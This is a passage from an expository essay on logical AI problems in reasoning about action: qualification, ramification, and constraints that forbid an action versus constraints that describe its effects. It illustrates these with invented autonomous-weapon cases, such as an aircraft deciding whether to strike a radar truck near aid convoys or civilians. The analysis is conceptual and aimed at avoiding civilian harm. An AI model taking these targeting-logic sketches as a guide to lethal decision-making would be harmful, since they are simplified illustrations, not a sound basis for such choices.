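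Some failures fit none of the explanations in the theory. In Thielscher's 1996 paper, a car fails to start, the driver waits, and then the car starts. A flat battery, or any other lasting fault, would also have stopped the car from starting after the wait. Thielscher calls such failures "miraculous." The program records them without a reason, and only if every listed explanation is impossible. This keeps the theory consistent and shows that the model is missing something, but it doesn't show what is missing or whether the failure will happen again.

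Thielscher and Yves Martin built these ideas into a programming language for robots, and Thielscher reports that it controlled robots successfully. The rankings in such a system are only as accurate as the designer's judgment of what is likely. In a war, an enemy may deliberately cause a failure in a way the designer ranked as unlikely. For instance, if the designer ranks equipment faults as likelier than jamming because faults were more common in trials, the enemy has a reason to use jamming.

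### Boarding a plane with a gun

Kvarnström and Doherty designed a logic with ground robots and unmanned aircraft in mind, in which each action has a switch called an enabling fluent. The switch is on by default at every moment, and the action has its usual effect only if the switch is on when someone attempts the action. Other rules can turn the switch off or leave unspecified whether it is on or off.

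They test the method on a story about three businessmen who try to board a flight to Stockholm. Boris has a gun in his pocket, Dimiter is drunk, and Erik is sober and unarmed. Under one rule, a gun in a passenger's pocket turns off the switch for boarding. Under another, drunkenness releases the switch from its default, so that it may be on or off, because airport security may or may not notice. Erik therefore boards and Boris does not. Dimiter boards in some models and stays at the airport in others, so the program does not predict what will happen to him.

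Kvarnström and Doherty call the effect of the gun a strong qualification and the effect of drunkenness a weak one. Thielscher uses "weak qualification" differently, to mean that the action takes place but has an unusual result.

The anomaly does not arise here, because a switch can leave its default position only when a stated rule allows it. If the glue example were written this way, no rule would turn off the gluing at the start, so the gluing would succeed. Once the block was stuck, the switch for moving it would turn off. Switches also reset themselves, so Boris can board as soon as he gets rid of the gun, without any further statement about guns. The designer can also make exceptions to exceptions. To let security officers board with guns, the designer gives the gun ban its own switch and adds a rule that turns it off for them.

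However, the method is poor at diagnosis. If an action fails and no listed obstacle was present, the program cannot infer that there was some other obstacle, whereas Thielscher's can. Kvarnström and Doherty say that their story assumes all the reasons boarding might fail are known, and that they are mainly interested in prediction. But their logic handles actions that take time and overlap, which Thielscher's 1996 theory does not, although he later described extensions for simultaneous actions.

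They doubt that there is a single best solution, since a method that works well for planning may work badly for finding out what went wrong. An aircraft hunting for a radar would have to plan the strike and, if the missile missed, work out why before firing another.

### An aid convoy near the radar

The anomaly takes a more serious form in the order to destroy the truck-mounted radar. What follows is an invented illustration and does not describe any real system. The aircraft has found the truck, but needs ten minutes to get into position. An aid convoy is due to pass the truck at that time. The programmer has written three statements:

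- The convoy arrives on schedule unless something abnormal delays it.
- The aircraft may strike unless something abnormal rules the strike out.
- If the convoy is beside the truck, that rules the strike out.

Anyone reading these statements would conclude that the convoy will arrive and that the aircraft must not fire. Naive minimization does not support this conclusion. In the intended model, the convoy is on time, and the only exception is that the strike is ruled out. In an anomalous model, the strike goes ahead, and the only exception is that the convoy is late for no reason, so this model is just as minimal.

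The danger depends on how the program uses the models. A cautious program, which fires only if the strike is allowed in every minimal model, would hold its fire, but for a poor reason, since it would not have concluded that the convoy was coming. A program that searches for any minimal model in which it reaches its goal would find the one with the late convoy and plan the strike.

Thielscher's repair gives the right answer. The convoy's arrival causes the strike to be ruled out, while nothing causes a delay, so the program assumes no delay and concludes that it may not fire. The programmer could also remove this particular anomaly by requiring the aircraft to establish that there is no convoy beside the truck before firing. But that would put the condition back on the list of things to check, and the default was meant to cover whatever the list leaves out.

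### Acting on a default

Suppose the aid agency then sends a second convoy and nobody tells the aircraft. Nothing in the repaired theory implies that this convoy is there, so the program assumes that it isn't. The reasoning is as correct as before, but the aircraft fires at a truck with aid workers beside it.

McCarthy warned that a conclusion from circumscription is correct only if the program took all the relevant facts into account. By convention, nothing relevant to a puzzle exists beyond what the text and common sense supply, so the solver can treat circumscription as a rule of inference. Someone who met the missionaries and cannibals on a real riverbank would have no such convention, and McCarthy says that for this person circumscription would be only a "rule of conjecture." He adds that a program might carry out its plan immediately or, more cautiously, first look for facts that could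 change the plan. Circumscription does not determine which it should do, and McCarthy leaves the choice to further rules of thumb, which the designer has to write for each domain.

Defaults do not fully solve the problem of time either. Before a program can assume that nothing is wrong, it has to check that this assumption is consistent with the rest of its information. Thielscher points out that in a standard reasoning system, this means considering and excluding every potential obstacle in the theory, which is the work defaults were supposed to save. He leaves this part of the problem unsolved and suspects that it needs a different kind of computation, in which the program ignores an obstacle until some piece of information suggests it.

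The theories also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. Thielscher's rankings reflect only how likely an explanation is, so they don't distinguish a mistake about a toy block from a mistake about a convoy. McCarthy comes close to this issue in an example about a traveler who has to cross railroad tracks to catch a train. If the train may be coming, the traveler should take the bridge instead of walking across the tracks. But the traveler should not conclude that the train is already there, because then it would seem too late to catch it and hurrying would be pointless. McCarthy concedes that circumscription, which doesn't deal directly with what is merely possible, might not handle this case entirely well.

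Similarly, an aircraft that has no report of a convoy can reasonably assume the road is empty when it plans its route, because it can easily change course later. Before it fires, though, the mere possibility of a convoy may be reason enough to look again. How long it should look depends on how likely a convoy is, how many people might be in it, and how soon the truck could drive away. The designer has to get these figures from outside the logic.

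## Why indirect effects cannot simply be listed

*Cognitive Wheels*, by Dennett, describes a robot called R1 that knew a time bomb was on a wagon but drew no conclusion from this fact, which could have saved it. Its successor, R1D1, had finished considering the color of the walls and was starting to prove that the wagon's wheels would make more turns than the wagon had wheels when the bomb exploded.

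A third robot, R2D1, could label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sat outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, until its bomb went off too. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, expects autonomous weapons without a solution to the frame problem either to act rashly like R1 or to sit idle like its successors.

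R1 had no working method for deriving indirect effects. R1D1 had one but also spent time on things that would stay the same and on consequences that made no difference. A planner needs a method that derives the changes an action brings about without spending time on everything else.

### The problem and its name

Ginsberg and Smith illustrate the ramification problem with a robot that moves a bookcase. Everything on the shelves moves too, and the bookcase may cover a heating duct or a picture where it ends up. These effects depend on what is on the shelves and where the duct is, so they don't belong in a general description of moving a bookcase. The ramification problem is to work out what must change when someone acts, and Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, calls it the "dual" of the frame problem, which is to work out what stays the same.

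Indirect effects can also form long chains. In Thielscher's example, someone flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room walks into a chair, which falls into a television set. The set implodes, and this sets off the fire alarm.

Ginsberg and Smith credit the name "ramification problem" to J. J. Finger, and later authors have often traced the problem itself to Finger's 1987 Stanford thesis. Thielscher points out that the thesis was about something slightly different. Finger used "ramifications" to mean the logical consequences of a planner's goal, and used them to narrow the search for a plan. For example, if the goal is to light a lamp that needs two closed switches, the planner can discard any plan that leaves one open. Finger was working out what else must be true when a goal is achieved, whereas the ramification problem is how to work out what else an action changes.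 According to Thielscher, Ginsberg and Smith suggested the name for the problem, inspired by Finger's work.

### Writing every effect into the action laws

The simplest approach is to list the indirect effects anyway. In Thielscher's circuit, the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed, and the law for closing switch 1 covers only the movement of the switch. A designer could replace it with two longer laws, one for each position of the other switch:

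⟨ {¬sw1, sw2, ¬light}, toggle1, {sw1, sw2, light} ⟩

⟨ {¬sw1, ¬sw2, ¬light}, toggle1, {sw1, ¬sw2, ¬light} ⟩

These two laws give the right answer and are easy to write. But suppose the main switch is part of n small circuits, each with its own lamp and switch. The effect of flipping the main switch then depends on its position and those of the n other switches. Each combination of positions needs its own law, so this single action needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws. That is 2,048 laws for ten circuits and more than two million for 20.

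Part of this explosion comes from the format, which requires every law to state the action's entire effect. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a language in which each effect can have its own condition. For example, dropping an object breaks it only if it is fragile. In this language, 20 conditional effects would cover the ten lamps, ten for turning them on and ten for turning them off.

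Even with conditional effects, Thielscher's other objection remains that one new constraint may force the designer to rewrite every existing law. If someone adds a bell that rings whenever the third lamp is on, the designer has to find every action that can light that lamp and add the ringing to its law. *The Ramification Problem* (2000), a later chapter by Thielscher, explains that an action law is supposed to specify the action's whole effect, but even an action with few direct effects can start a long chain of indirect ones.

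Lin calls listing all effects in a complex domain "a difficult if not impossible task" and gives the example of a large computer program. Many of its variables may point to the same place in memory, so it is hard to list everything that changes when the program alters one of them. But the principle behind the list can be stated in one sentence: variables that point to the same place change in the same way. This suggests writing down the principle and letting a reasoning program derive the list from it.

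### Constraints and the smallest change

For the circuit, the principle is the state constraint sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light. The program still needs a rule for applying this constraint. An obvious candidate is to assume that the world changes no more than it must, which is also a natural way to express persistence.

In *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith developed a method in which the program keeps as many statements from its old description as it can. Winslett found that the results depended on how the designer had written the description. In one example, moving a television onto a vent had two possible outcomes if the description stated that the room was not stuffy, but only one if the designer left that statement out because it followed from the others.

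Winslett therefore compares states of the world instead of descriptions. A state is a possible result of an action if it meets two conditions:

1. The action's direct effects and all the constraints are true in it.
2. No other state that meets the first condition differs from the original state on fewer fluents.

As in circumscription, "fewer" means that one set of changes lies wholly inside the other. In the circuit, switch 1 starts open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. After someone closes switch 1, there are four combinations to consider:

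| State after closing switch 1 | What has changed | Does it satisfy the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 closed, light off | Switch 1 | No |
| Switch 2 closed, light on | Switch 1 and the light | Yes |
| Switch 2 open, light off | Switch 1 and switch 2 | Yes |
| Switch 2 open, light on | Switch 1, switch 2 and the light | No |

Two states satisfy the constraint, and neither set of changes contains the other, so both count as possible results. In the expected result, closing the first switch turns on the light. In the other, closing the first switch makes the second one spring open, and the light stays off. Counting the changes wouldn't help choose between them, because there are two in each case.

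The constraint is true. It implies that if switch 1 is closed and the light is off, switch 2 must be open, and an electrician looking at the circuit could safely draw that conclusion. Thielscher's point is that this implication can be used to infer the circuit's current state, but not to predict what closing a switch will do. A program cannot distinguish these two uses from the logical formula alone.

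Winslett was aware of such results and gives an example set in Aunt Agatha's living room. A television stands on one of two floor vents and a birdcage on the other, which makes the room stuffy. A newspaper and a magazine lie on the floor. Agatha's robot then moves the television to the floor. We would expect this to clear the vent and stop the room being stuffy, but the method allows five other results. In one of them, the newspaper flies onto the free vent, so the room stays stuffy. Winslett replies that nothing in the description rules this out, and that a vent with strong enough suction might pull the newspaper onto it.

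Winslett proposes ranking the kinds of change. If the program puts a higher priority on avoiding changes of location than on avoiding changes in stuffiness, only the expected result is left. Ranking also works for the simple circuit if the program puts a higher priority on keeping the switches unchanged than on keeping the lamp unchanged.

Thielscher shows that ranking becomes difficult in a slightly larger circuit. Switch 1 feeds the lamp when it is up and a relay when it is down. Current reaches the relay only if switch 3 is closed, and the relay, once activated, pulls switch 2 open. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the lamp and relay are off. Closing switch 3 should activate the relay, which should open switch 2. But the ranking also permits a result in which switch 1 jumps up by itself, the relay stays off, and the lamp comes on. In each result,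 one switch moves besides switch 3, so a preference for leaving switches alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The trouble is that switch 2 both affects the lamp and is affected by the relay. A designer can get the right answer by ranking switch 1 above switch 2, but would have to trace the effects through the whole circuit to discover this, and again after each extension to the circuit.

### One-way causes

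Earlier theories counted a change as an indirect effect if performing the action implied it. In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner count it only if the action caused it. They write causal laws as rules that work in one direction. For example, being dead causes a turkey not to walk, so shooting a walking turkey dead also stops it from walking. In ordinary logic, "dead turkeys don't walk" also implies that walking turkeys are alive. The causal rule correctly can't be reversed this way, because walking doesn't cause a turkey to be alive.

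One-way rules can still give strange results if the program also searches for the smallest change. McCain and Turner describe a household that always has water but has run out of wine, and an action that puts either water or wine on the table. They say that an earlier method by Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg, which combines one-way rules with minimal change, allows a result in which wine is on the table and the household has therefore acquired some. McCain and Turner's own method allows only water, because serving a drink does not cause anyone to have wine.

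Thielscher's version is a procedure that a program can follow step by step. It uses causal relationships of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε is a change that has just happened, ρ is the further change it brings about, and Φ is a condition that must hold. The circuit needs four:

- sw1 causes light if sw2
- sw2 causes light if sw1
- ¬sw1 causes ¬light
- ¬sw2 causes ¬light

To find out what happens when someone closes switch 1, the program does the following:

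1. It applies the action law. This gives the intermediate state {sw1, sw2, ¬light}, and the program records sw1 as an effect.
2. It looks for a causal relationship whose cause is among the recorded effects, whose condition holds, and whose result is not yet true. Here it finds "sw1 causes light if sw2".
3. It makes that change and records it. The state is now {sw1, sw2, light}, and the recorded effects are sw1 and light.
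4. It checks the constraints. This state satisfies them, so it is a possible result. If it did not, the program would return to step 2.

Switch 2 cannot spring open, because no relationship on the list changes a switch's position. The law of persistence is unchanged, but the program now treats the state the law produces as provisional.

The main switch with ten small circuits needs 40 causal relationships instead of 2,048 laws, and flipping it triggers at most ten of them. Adding an eleventh circuit would double the number of laws, but it adds only four causal relationships and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In the relay circuit, the designer writes that switch 3 affects the relay and that the relay affects switch 2. The program connects the two, so the designer doesn't have to write that switch 3 affects switch 2.

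### Why the program has to remember what it changed

The record of effects may look like unnecessary bookkeeping, since the intermediate state already shows which switches are closed. Thielscher justifies it with two switches joined by a spring so that they can't both be closed. Closing either one forces the other open:

- sw1 causes ¬sw2
- sw2 causes ¬sw1

Suppose switch 2 is closed and someone closes switch 1. In the intermediate state both are closed, and switch 2 should then open. If switch 1 is closed first and someone then closes switch 2, the intermediate state is the same, but switch 1 should open. A program cannot determine from the state alone which switch has just moved. With the record of what changed, it can treat only the change to the newly closed switch as a possible cause.

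Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Lin's best-known example is a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens the lid whenever both latches are up. One latch is up, the other is down, and the suitcase is closed. If someone lifts the second latch, the suitcase should open. But a program given only the constraint that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up may infer that the first latch moves down and the suitcase stays closed, the same mistake as in the circuit example.

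Lin argues that constraints about which fluents are true are too weak to prevent this. The remedy is a new predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes the fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

up(latch1, s) ∧ up(latch2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

The program then uses circumscription to assume that the only causes are those the rules supply. Nothing causes the first latch to move, so it stays up. The designer deliberately left out of the rule any effect of pushing a latch back down, because doing that doesn't close an open suitcase. The lamp, however, goes off as soon as either switch opens, and the designer has to know this difference.

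### A flash of light

Thielscher's procedure differs most clearly from minimal change when a brief event has a lasting effect. In a third circuit, closing switch 1 sends current both to the lamp and to a relay that opens switch 2, which turns the lamp off again. A nearby detector switches on if it registers light, and then stays on. The lamp will be off at the end, but the detector's final state depends on whether the lamp glowed before the relay acted.

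The procedure finds both outcomes because it can apply the causal relationships in different orders. If it deals with the relay first, the lamp never lights. If it deals with the lamp first, the light can trigger the detector before the relay cuts the current. A method based on minimal change finds only the first outcome, since the second includes all the same changes plus one more. It would therefore rule out the possibility that the detector is triggered. Thielscher concludes that a method should avoid uncaused changes, even if this sometimes means accepting more changes than the minimum. His treatment of abnormalities in the qualification problem follows the same principle.

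However, the different orders do not represent measured time. Even if an engineer knows that the relay opens the switch long before the lamp could begin to glow, the procedure still lists the flash as possible unless the designer adds that information in some form. A cautious planner can tolerate an extra possibility, but a long list of outcomes that cannot happen would make it hard to plan anything.

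In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak found that the main causal theories that attach causation to fluents all fail when actions have both uncertain and indirect effects. For instance, kicking a table may or may not knock a switch that controls a lamp. Herzig and Varzinczak propose stating which facts each action can change, without saying that it must change them.

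### Indirect and delayed effects

All of these procedures place the indirect effects in the same step as the action. This is reasonable for a lamp, but less so for the chain of events that ends with the fire alarm. A designer could have the alarm already ringing in the state that follows flipping the switch, or have the chair falling in that state and hitting the television in the next one. Thielscher calls effects that should have their own step "delayed".

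His guideline that one step lasts until someone can act again also separates indirect effects from delayed ones. Nobody can act between the closing of a switch and the lighting of a lamp, so the light is an indirect effect. Someone might catch the chair before it crashes, so the crash is a delayed effect. Whether an effect counts as indirect or delayed therefore depends on who is present. A person next to the chair may be able to catch it, while a robot across the room cannot.

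If the model treats the whole chain as one step, the planner cannot plan to catch the chair, because the model has no moment when the chair is falling. If the model splits the chain into several steps, the planner has to look several steps ahead to predict the alarm. Suppose a missile sets fire to dry grass beside the radar truck, and the fire reaches a barn 20 minutes later. People could put the fire out in the meantime, so the burning barn is a delayed effect. A planner that checked only the state right after the strike would find burning grass and an undamaged barn.

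The guideline therefore helps a designer divide up time, but it doesn't settle which effects matter. The missile started the fire in both versions of the model. How much of the resulting harm to civilians an attacker must foresee is a legal question.

### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Thielscher has designers supply the constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others. A program then generates the causal relationships, so designers don't have to write every one by hand. For the first circuit, the list has two entries: switch 1 can influence the light, and so can switch 2.

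The program first splits the constraint into simpler statements, each of which says that at least one of several things is true. One of them is:

¬sw1 ∨ ¬sw2 ∨ light

If switch 1 closes while switch 2 is closed and the light is off, this statement becomes false. Turning on the light or opening switch 2 would make it true again. The list of influences allows only the first repair, so the program creates the rule "sw1 causes light if sw2". Without the list, the program could just as well create "sw1 causes ¬sw2 if ¬light", which would make switch 2 spring open as before.

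In the worst case, splitting the constraints produces exponentially many relationships. Thielscher expects this to be rare, because each constraint in a large domain usually mentions only a few fluents, so the number of relationships grows in proportion to the size of the domain. That expectation is sensible for equipment that engineers build from separate parts, but less certain for a town, where roads, power, water and people affect one another in many ways.

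The repair depends on the list of influences, which a person has to supply. General knowledge about switches is not enough to write it, because switches do not usually move other switches but do if a spring or a relay connects them. The right direction for an influence may also depend on how the designer describes an action. Thielscher considers a lamp that either of two switches can turn on, and an action called "turn on the light" whose direct effect is that the lamp is lit. To conclude that someone must have closed one of the switches, the program needs an influence from the lamp to the switches, which is the reverse of the physical direction. The designer must also decide whether a constraint describes effects, since some constraints, such as an emperor's decree, forbid an action instead.

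In Lin's 2003 system, the user writes the direct effects of each action and a set of causal rules, and the system compiles them into a complete description of every action, including its indirect effects. A computer can therefore produce the full list of effects for a domain with a fixed, finite set of objects, but a person still supplies the rules.

Under one of Lin's rules, a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. A similar rule about wagons would have been enough for R1, which already knew that the bomb was on the wagon. R1D1 would not have needed its proof about the walls' color either, because no rule connects wagons with paint and the color would have persisted. But Thielscher notes that nobody can expect a program to derive an effect that nothing in its description hints at. If the bomb had a motion-sensitive fuse and the designers had written no rule about fuses, the robot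 would have correctly predicted that the bomb would come out with the battery. It could then have planned to unload the bomb in the corridor, and the bomb would have exploded as soon as the wagon moved.

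## Whether a constraint forbids an action or describes its effects

A car's engine cannot run while its exhaust is blocked. This is a state constraint, like the one that connects the lamp to its two switches. If a driver turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe, two outcomes satisfy the constraint. Either the engine doesn't start, or it starts and blows the potato out. A program therefore can't use the constraint alone to predict which will happen. The answer can depend on the engine, since, as Ginsberg and Smith remark, a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not keep the space shuttle on the ground.

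The constraint that an engine can't run with a potato in its tailpipe can supply either a hidden precondition for starting the engine (a qualification) or an indirect effect of starting it, in which the potato flies out (a ramification). The constraint's logical form doesn't show which applies. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, observes that anyone who adds actions to an existing set of state constraints has to deal with both.

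### Labeling the constraints that can block an action

In one of Ginsberg and Smith's examples, block C sits on block B, only one block fits on top of another, and a robot tries to put block A on B. A program that changes whatever it must to satisfy the constraint will conclude that C is no longer on B, as if A had knocked it off. That would be correct for a powerful robot arm, but not for one that stops when it meets an obstacle.

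In their solution, the designer lists, for each action, the constraints that can block it. The program first works out the result as if the listed constraints did not exist, which puts both A and C on B. It then checks this result against the list. Since the result violates the constraint on space, the move is impossible.

The method handles the two blocks joined by a rod, because B has moved away by the time the program checks. It also catches obstacles that the action itself creates. If a pulley links A and B so that moving A halfway toward B brings B to the same spot, the program finds that the move fails, even though the spot was empty at the start. When nothing blocks an action, the check takes almost no extra computing time.

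The designer still has to write the lists, and whether a constraint belongs on one can depend on the circumstances. For instance, a strong draft might stop someone from covering a room's last open vent with a light object, but not with a heavy one. Ginsberg and Smith also concede that some qualifications do not follow from any constraint. If a bookcase is too heavy for the robot, the designer may have to write that down as an ordinary precondition.

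### The emperor's decree

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter separated "ramification constraints", which yield indirect effects, from "qualification constraints", which yield preconditions. In McCain and Turner's simplified version of Lin and Reiter's example, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow at a time. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow too.

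Let Y1 mean that the first block is yellow and Y2 that the second is. McCain and Turner can write the decree as either of two one-way rules:

- As a ramification constraint: True ⇒ ¬(Y1 ∧ Y2)
- As a qualification constraint: (Y1 ∧ Y2) ⇒ False

The program may use the decree as a premise in any calculation if the decree is a ramification constraint, but only to reject a state in which both blocks are yellow if the decree is a qualification constraint.

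To test whether a state could result from an action, the program collects the facts that are the same before and after, adds the action's direct effect, and applies the rules. The state passes if the program derives exactly the facts in it, with none missing and no contradiction. Here the direct effect is Y1, which leaves two states to test:

| State after painting the first block | Ramification constraint | Qualification constraint |
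|---|---|---|
| Both blocks are yellow | Fails, because it contradicts the decree | Fails, because it contradicts the decree |
| Only the first block is yellow | Passes, because Y1 and the decree imply ¬Y2 | Fails, because the program cannot derive ¬Y2 |

Under the ramification constraint, painting the first block changes the color of the second. Under the qualification constraint, no state qualifies as a result of painting the first block, so the action is impossible. McCain and Turner consider this the intuitive answer.

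In ordinary logic the two rules would be equivalent, since both exclude only the state with two yellow blocks. McCain and Turner explain the difference using partial states, which leave some fluents undecided. The ramification constraint requires the decree to be true in every partial state, which rules out any where the first block is yellow and the second block's color is undecided. The qualification constraint allows that partial state, because it requires only that the decree is never false.

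### Changes that an action implies but does not cause

McCain and Turner's general principle is that nobody can perform an action if it implies a change that it does not cause. Given the decree, painting the first block yellow implies that the second stops being yellow. But painting one block does not change the color of the other, so the principle rules out the action.

The same principle applies when a turkey is dead and an action's direct effect is that the turkey walks. If the designer writes "walking turkeys are alive" as a state constraint, a program that looks for the smallest change infers that the action revives the turkey. With McCain and Turner's one-way law that dead turkeys don't walk, no state passes the test. If the turkey is still dead, the law implies that it isn't walking, which contradicts the direct effect. If it is alive, nothing has caused it to revive.

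The program therefore implies that nobody can make a dead turkey walk, even though the designer never listed being alive as a precondition. Correct causal laws supply some preconditions that the designer didn't write, but only for obstacles the laws already mention.

### No strike while a civilian is within the radius

Suppose the order to destroy the truck-mounted radar includes the rule "no strike while a civilian is within the radius", meaning a set distance from the truck. Let firing mean that a strike is under way and civilian that a civilian is within the radius. As a constraint, the rule has the same form as the decree:

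¬(firing ∧ civilian)

A civilian is near the truck, and the aircraft has not fired. If the designer encodes the rule as a ramification constraint, the only possible result of firing is that the strike is under way and the civilian is outside the radius, so the program infers that firing removes the civilian from the radius. This prediction is absurd, and it is dangerous in a planner, because a planner with the goal of getting the civilian out of the radius could select firing as the way to do it.

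If the designer encodes the rule as a qualification constraint, no state satisfies it, and the program infers that firing is impossible. The aircraft holds its fire, as the commander wanted. But the inference is false, because the aircraft is able to fire a missile without permission.

This mistake matters when something goes wrong. Under Ginsberg and Smith's definition, an action that a constraint blocks leaves the world as it was, so the program would predict that the missile is still aboard and the radar still works after firing. The program also treats the rule as true in every state, so if it is told that a strike is under way, it will infer that no civilian is near. An investigator would need to find out whether that was true. If a sensor then detects a civilian, the program's description of the world contradicts itself.

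The constraints about the exhaust and the turkey are true of the world, whereas the emperor's decree and the rule about civilians concern what people and machines ought to do. The emperor can punish someone for painting the first block yellow, but his decree doesn't stop the paint from sticking. Calling the painting impossible would lead an obedient painter to act correctly, but it misdescribes what can happen in the kingdom.

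### Possible but forbidden

The strike needs a third reading, in which it is possible but forbidden, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, allows this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), modern deontic logic grew out of the logic of necessity, which it resembles in many ways. For example, something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory, just as something is possible if its opposite is not necessary. But unlike something necessary, something obligatory may not be true, because people violate their obligations.

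In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to define obligation in terms of necessity. In Anderson's version, p is obligatory if the absence of p necessarily brings about a violation. The same idea fits McCain and Turner's format. The designer adds a fluent called violation and puts it where the qualification constraint had "False":

(firing ∧ civilian) ⇒ violation

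If the aircraft fires now, the only state that passes the test is the one in which the strike is under way, the civilian is still there, and a violation has occurred.

| Reading of the rule | What the program infers about firing with a civilian near |
|---|---|
| Ramification constraint | The civilian will be gone |
| Qualification constraint | The aircraft cannot fire |
| Prohibition | The aircraft can fire, the civilian will still be there, and firing will break the rule |

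*A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to whole networks of states and actions. The framework colors each state, and each transition from one state to another, green if it is permitted and red if it is not. An action is possible if there is a transition for it, whatever the color. The paper recommends, but no longer requires, that a green transition from a green state always lead to another green state. With this condition, a designer who marks a state red doesn't have to mark the transitions into it from green states.

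The colors of states are not enough to show whether an action broke a rule. In one of their examples, a builder has agreed to follow safety rules. An unsafe action may cause an accident or finish the work without one, but the rules forbid it either way. Similarly, a strike with a civilian inside the radius breaks the commander's rule even if the civilian is unharmed.

In *(C+)++*, Sergot (2004) takes a language for describing actions that builds on McCain and Turner's ideas and adds statements about what is not permitted. Sergot treats whether a system should disable forbidden actions as a separate question. A weapon's model should therefore represent a forbidden strike as possible even if other software blocks it, such as the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed. Otherwise, engineers can't use the model to work out what happens if that software fails.

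### Duties that arise after a breach

A rule that someone can break may need further rules for what to do afterward. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The encyclopedia entry *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example that if you have hurt someone's feelings, you should make amends. If a program represents a breach as impossible, such rules never apply, because their conditions are never true in its model.

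They are hard to express even in deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. But in the standard system of deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The system doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so this is a contradiction. Rewriting the third statement as "it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" removes the contradiction, but the first statement alone implies this new version. It also implies "it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he tells them", so the rewritten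 rule is useless as guidance.

Suppose Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. He isn't going. "Deontic detachment" derives further duties from what ought to happen, so Jones ought to tell them because he ought to go. "Factual detachment" derives them from what does happen, so he ought not to tell them because he isn't going. Logicians disagree about which inference to give up. A weapon that has made a forbidden strike would need factual detachment. Suppose it ought to report "no strike" if it holds its fire and request medical help if it fires. Once it has fired, reasoning from its duty to hold its fire would lead it to report "no strike", which would be false and could leave the wounded without help.

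Factual detachment causes problems too, because it can make a forbidden act obligatory. In an example by James Forrester, Doe must not kill his mother, but if he does, he must kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently. In the standard system, whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, and killing someone gently implies killing them, so Doe would have a duty to kill his mother. A rule such as "if you fire near civilians, use the smaller warhead" could make a forbidden strike obligatory in the same way. Designers can avoid some of these problems by making duties such as requesting help apply only after the breach has happened and can't be undone.

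### Detecting a contradiction without repairing it

Database designers face a similar choice. When an update would violate a constraint, databases have traditionally canceled or changed the update. Ceri and Widom's *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance* describes an alternative in which the database automatically changes other data until the constraint holds again. *Deontic database constraints, violation and recovery* (1996) analyzes "soft" constraints, which the data ought to satisfy but may violate. Canceling the update corresponds to a qualification constraint, repairing the data corresponds to a ramification constraint, and allowing the violation corresponds to a prohibition.

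Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, examine this choice for knowledge graphs, which combine facts with general definitions and constraints so that a program called a reasoner can derive further facts. In their method, an action deletes some facts and inserts others, and the reasoner works out the indirect effects. If the result contradicts the constraints, the method stops and reports the contradiction, which is "not silently repaired."

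In a minimal example, nothing can belong to both class A and class B, an object belongs to A, and an action would put it in B. Either removing the object from A or refusing the action would keep the record consistent. Both repairs fit the constraint equally well, so Sharafi and Shahbazi conclude that someone has to supply a policy for choosing between them. If A is "places with civilians" and B is "places under attack", the system can either delete the civilians from the record or refuse the strike.

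Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that the method detects every contradiction between the updated facts and the constraints. They also prove that, if there is no contradiction, a new conclusion can appear only if the action added a fact, and an old one can disappear only if the action removed a fact from every set of facts that supported it. The method can also search for sequences of actions that end in a chosen contradiction. A designer could use this before a mission to look for ways a weapon might break a rule.

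The proofs assume that each action has exactly one result and that the initial facts are consistent. The method doesn't model sensing, and it treats anything the graph doesn't determine as unknown. An unrecorded civilian therefore produces no contradiction, much like the unreported second convoy. The method also stops at the first contradiction, so a designer who wants to plan for what happens after a breach still needs something like the violation fluent.

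The method can also mislead when knowledge is partial. Suppose the graph records only that a mechanic is in the truck or in a tent nearby. A strike destroys the truck, and the action inserts the fact that the mechanic is not in it. The reasoner then infers that the mechanic is in the tent. Sharafi and Shahbazi point out, using an abstract example of the same form, that Winslett's method does not draw this conclusion. It allows that the mechanic may have been in the truck and now be in neither place.

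Finally, the proofs assume that the reasoner always answers correctly. Sharafi and Shahbazi ran their tools with five existing reasoners on six test problems and got identical results. But some reasoners have a faster mode that updates earlier conclusions instead of starting again, and the modes Sharafi and Shahbazi could test gave some wrong answers after facts were removed. An aircraft that tracks people moving in and out of a radius would have to remove facts constantly.

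## Rules of engagement as conditions with open-ended exceptions

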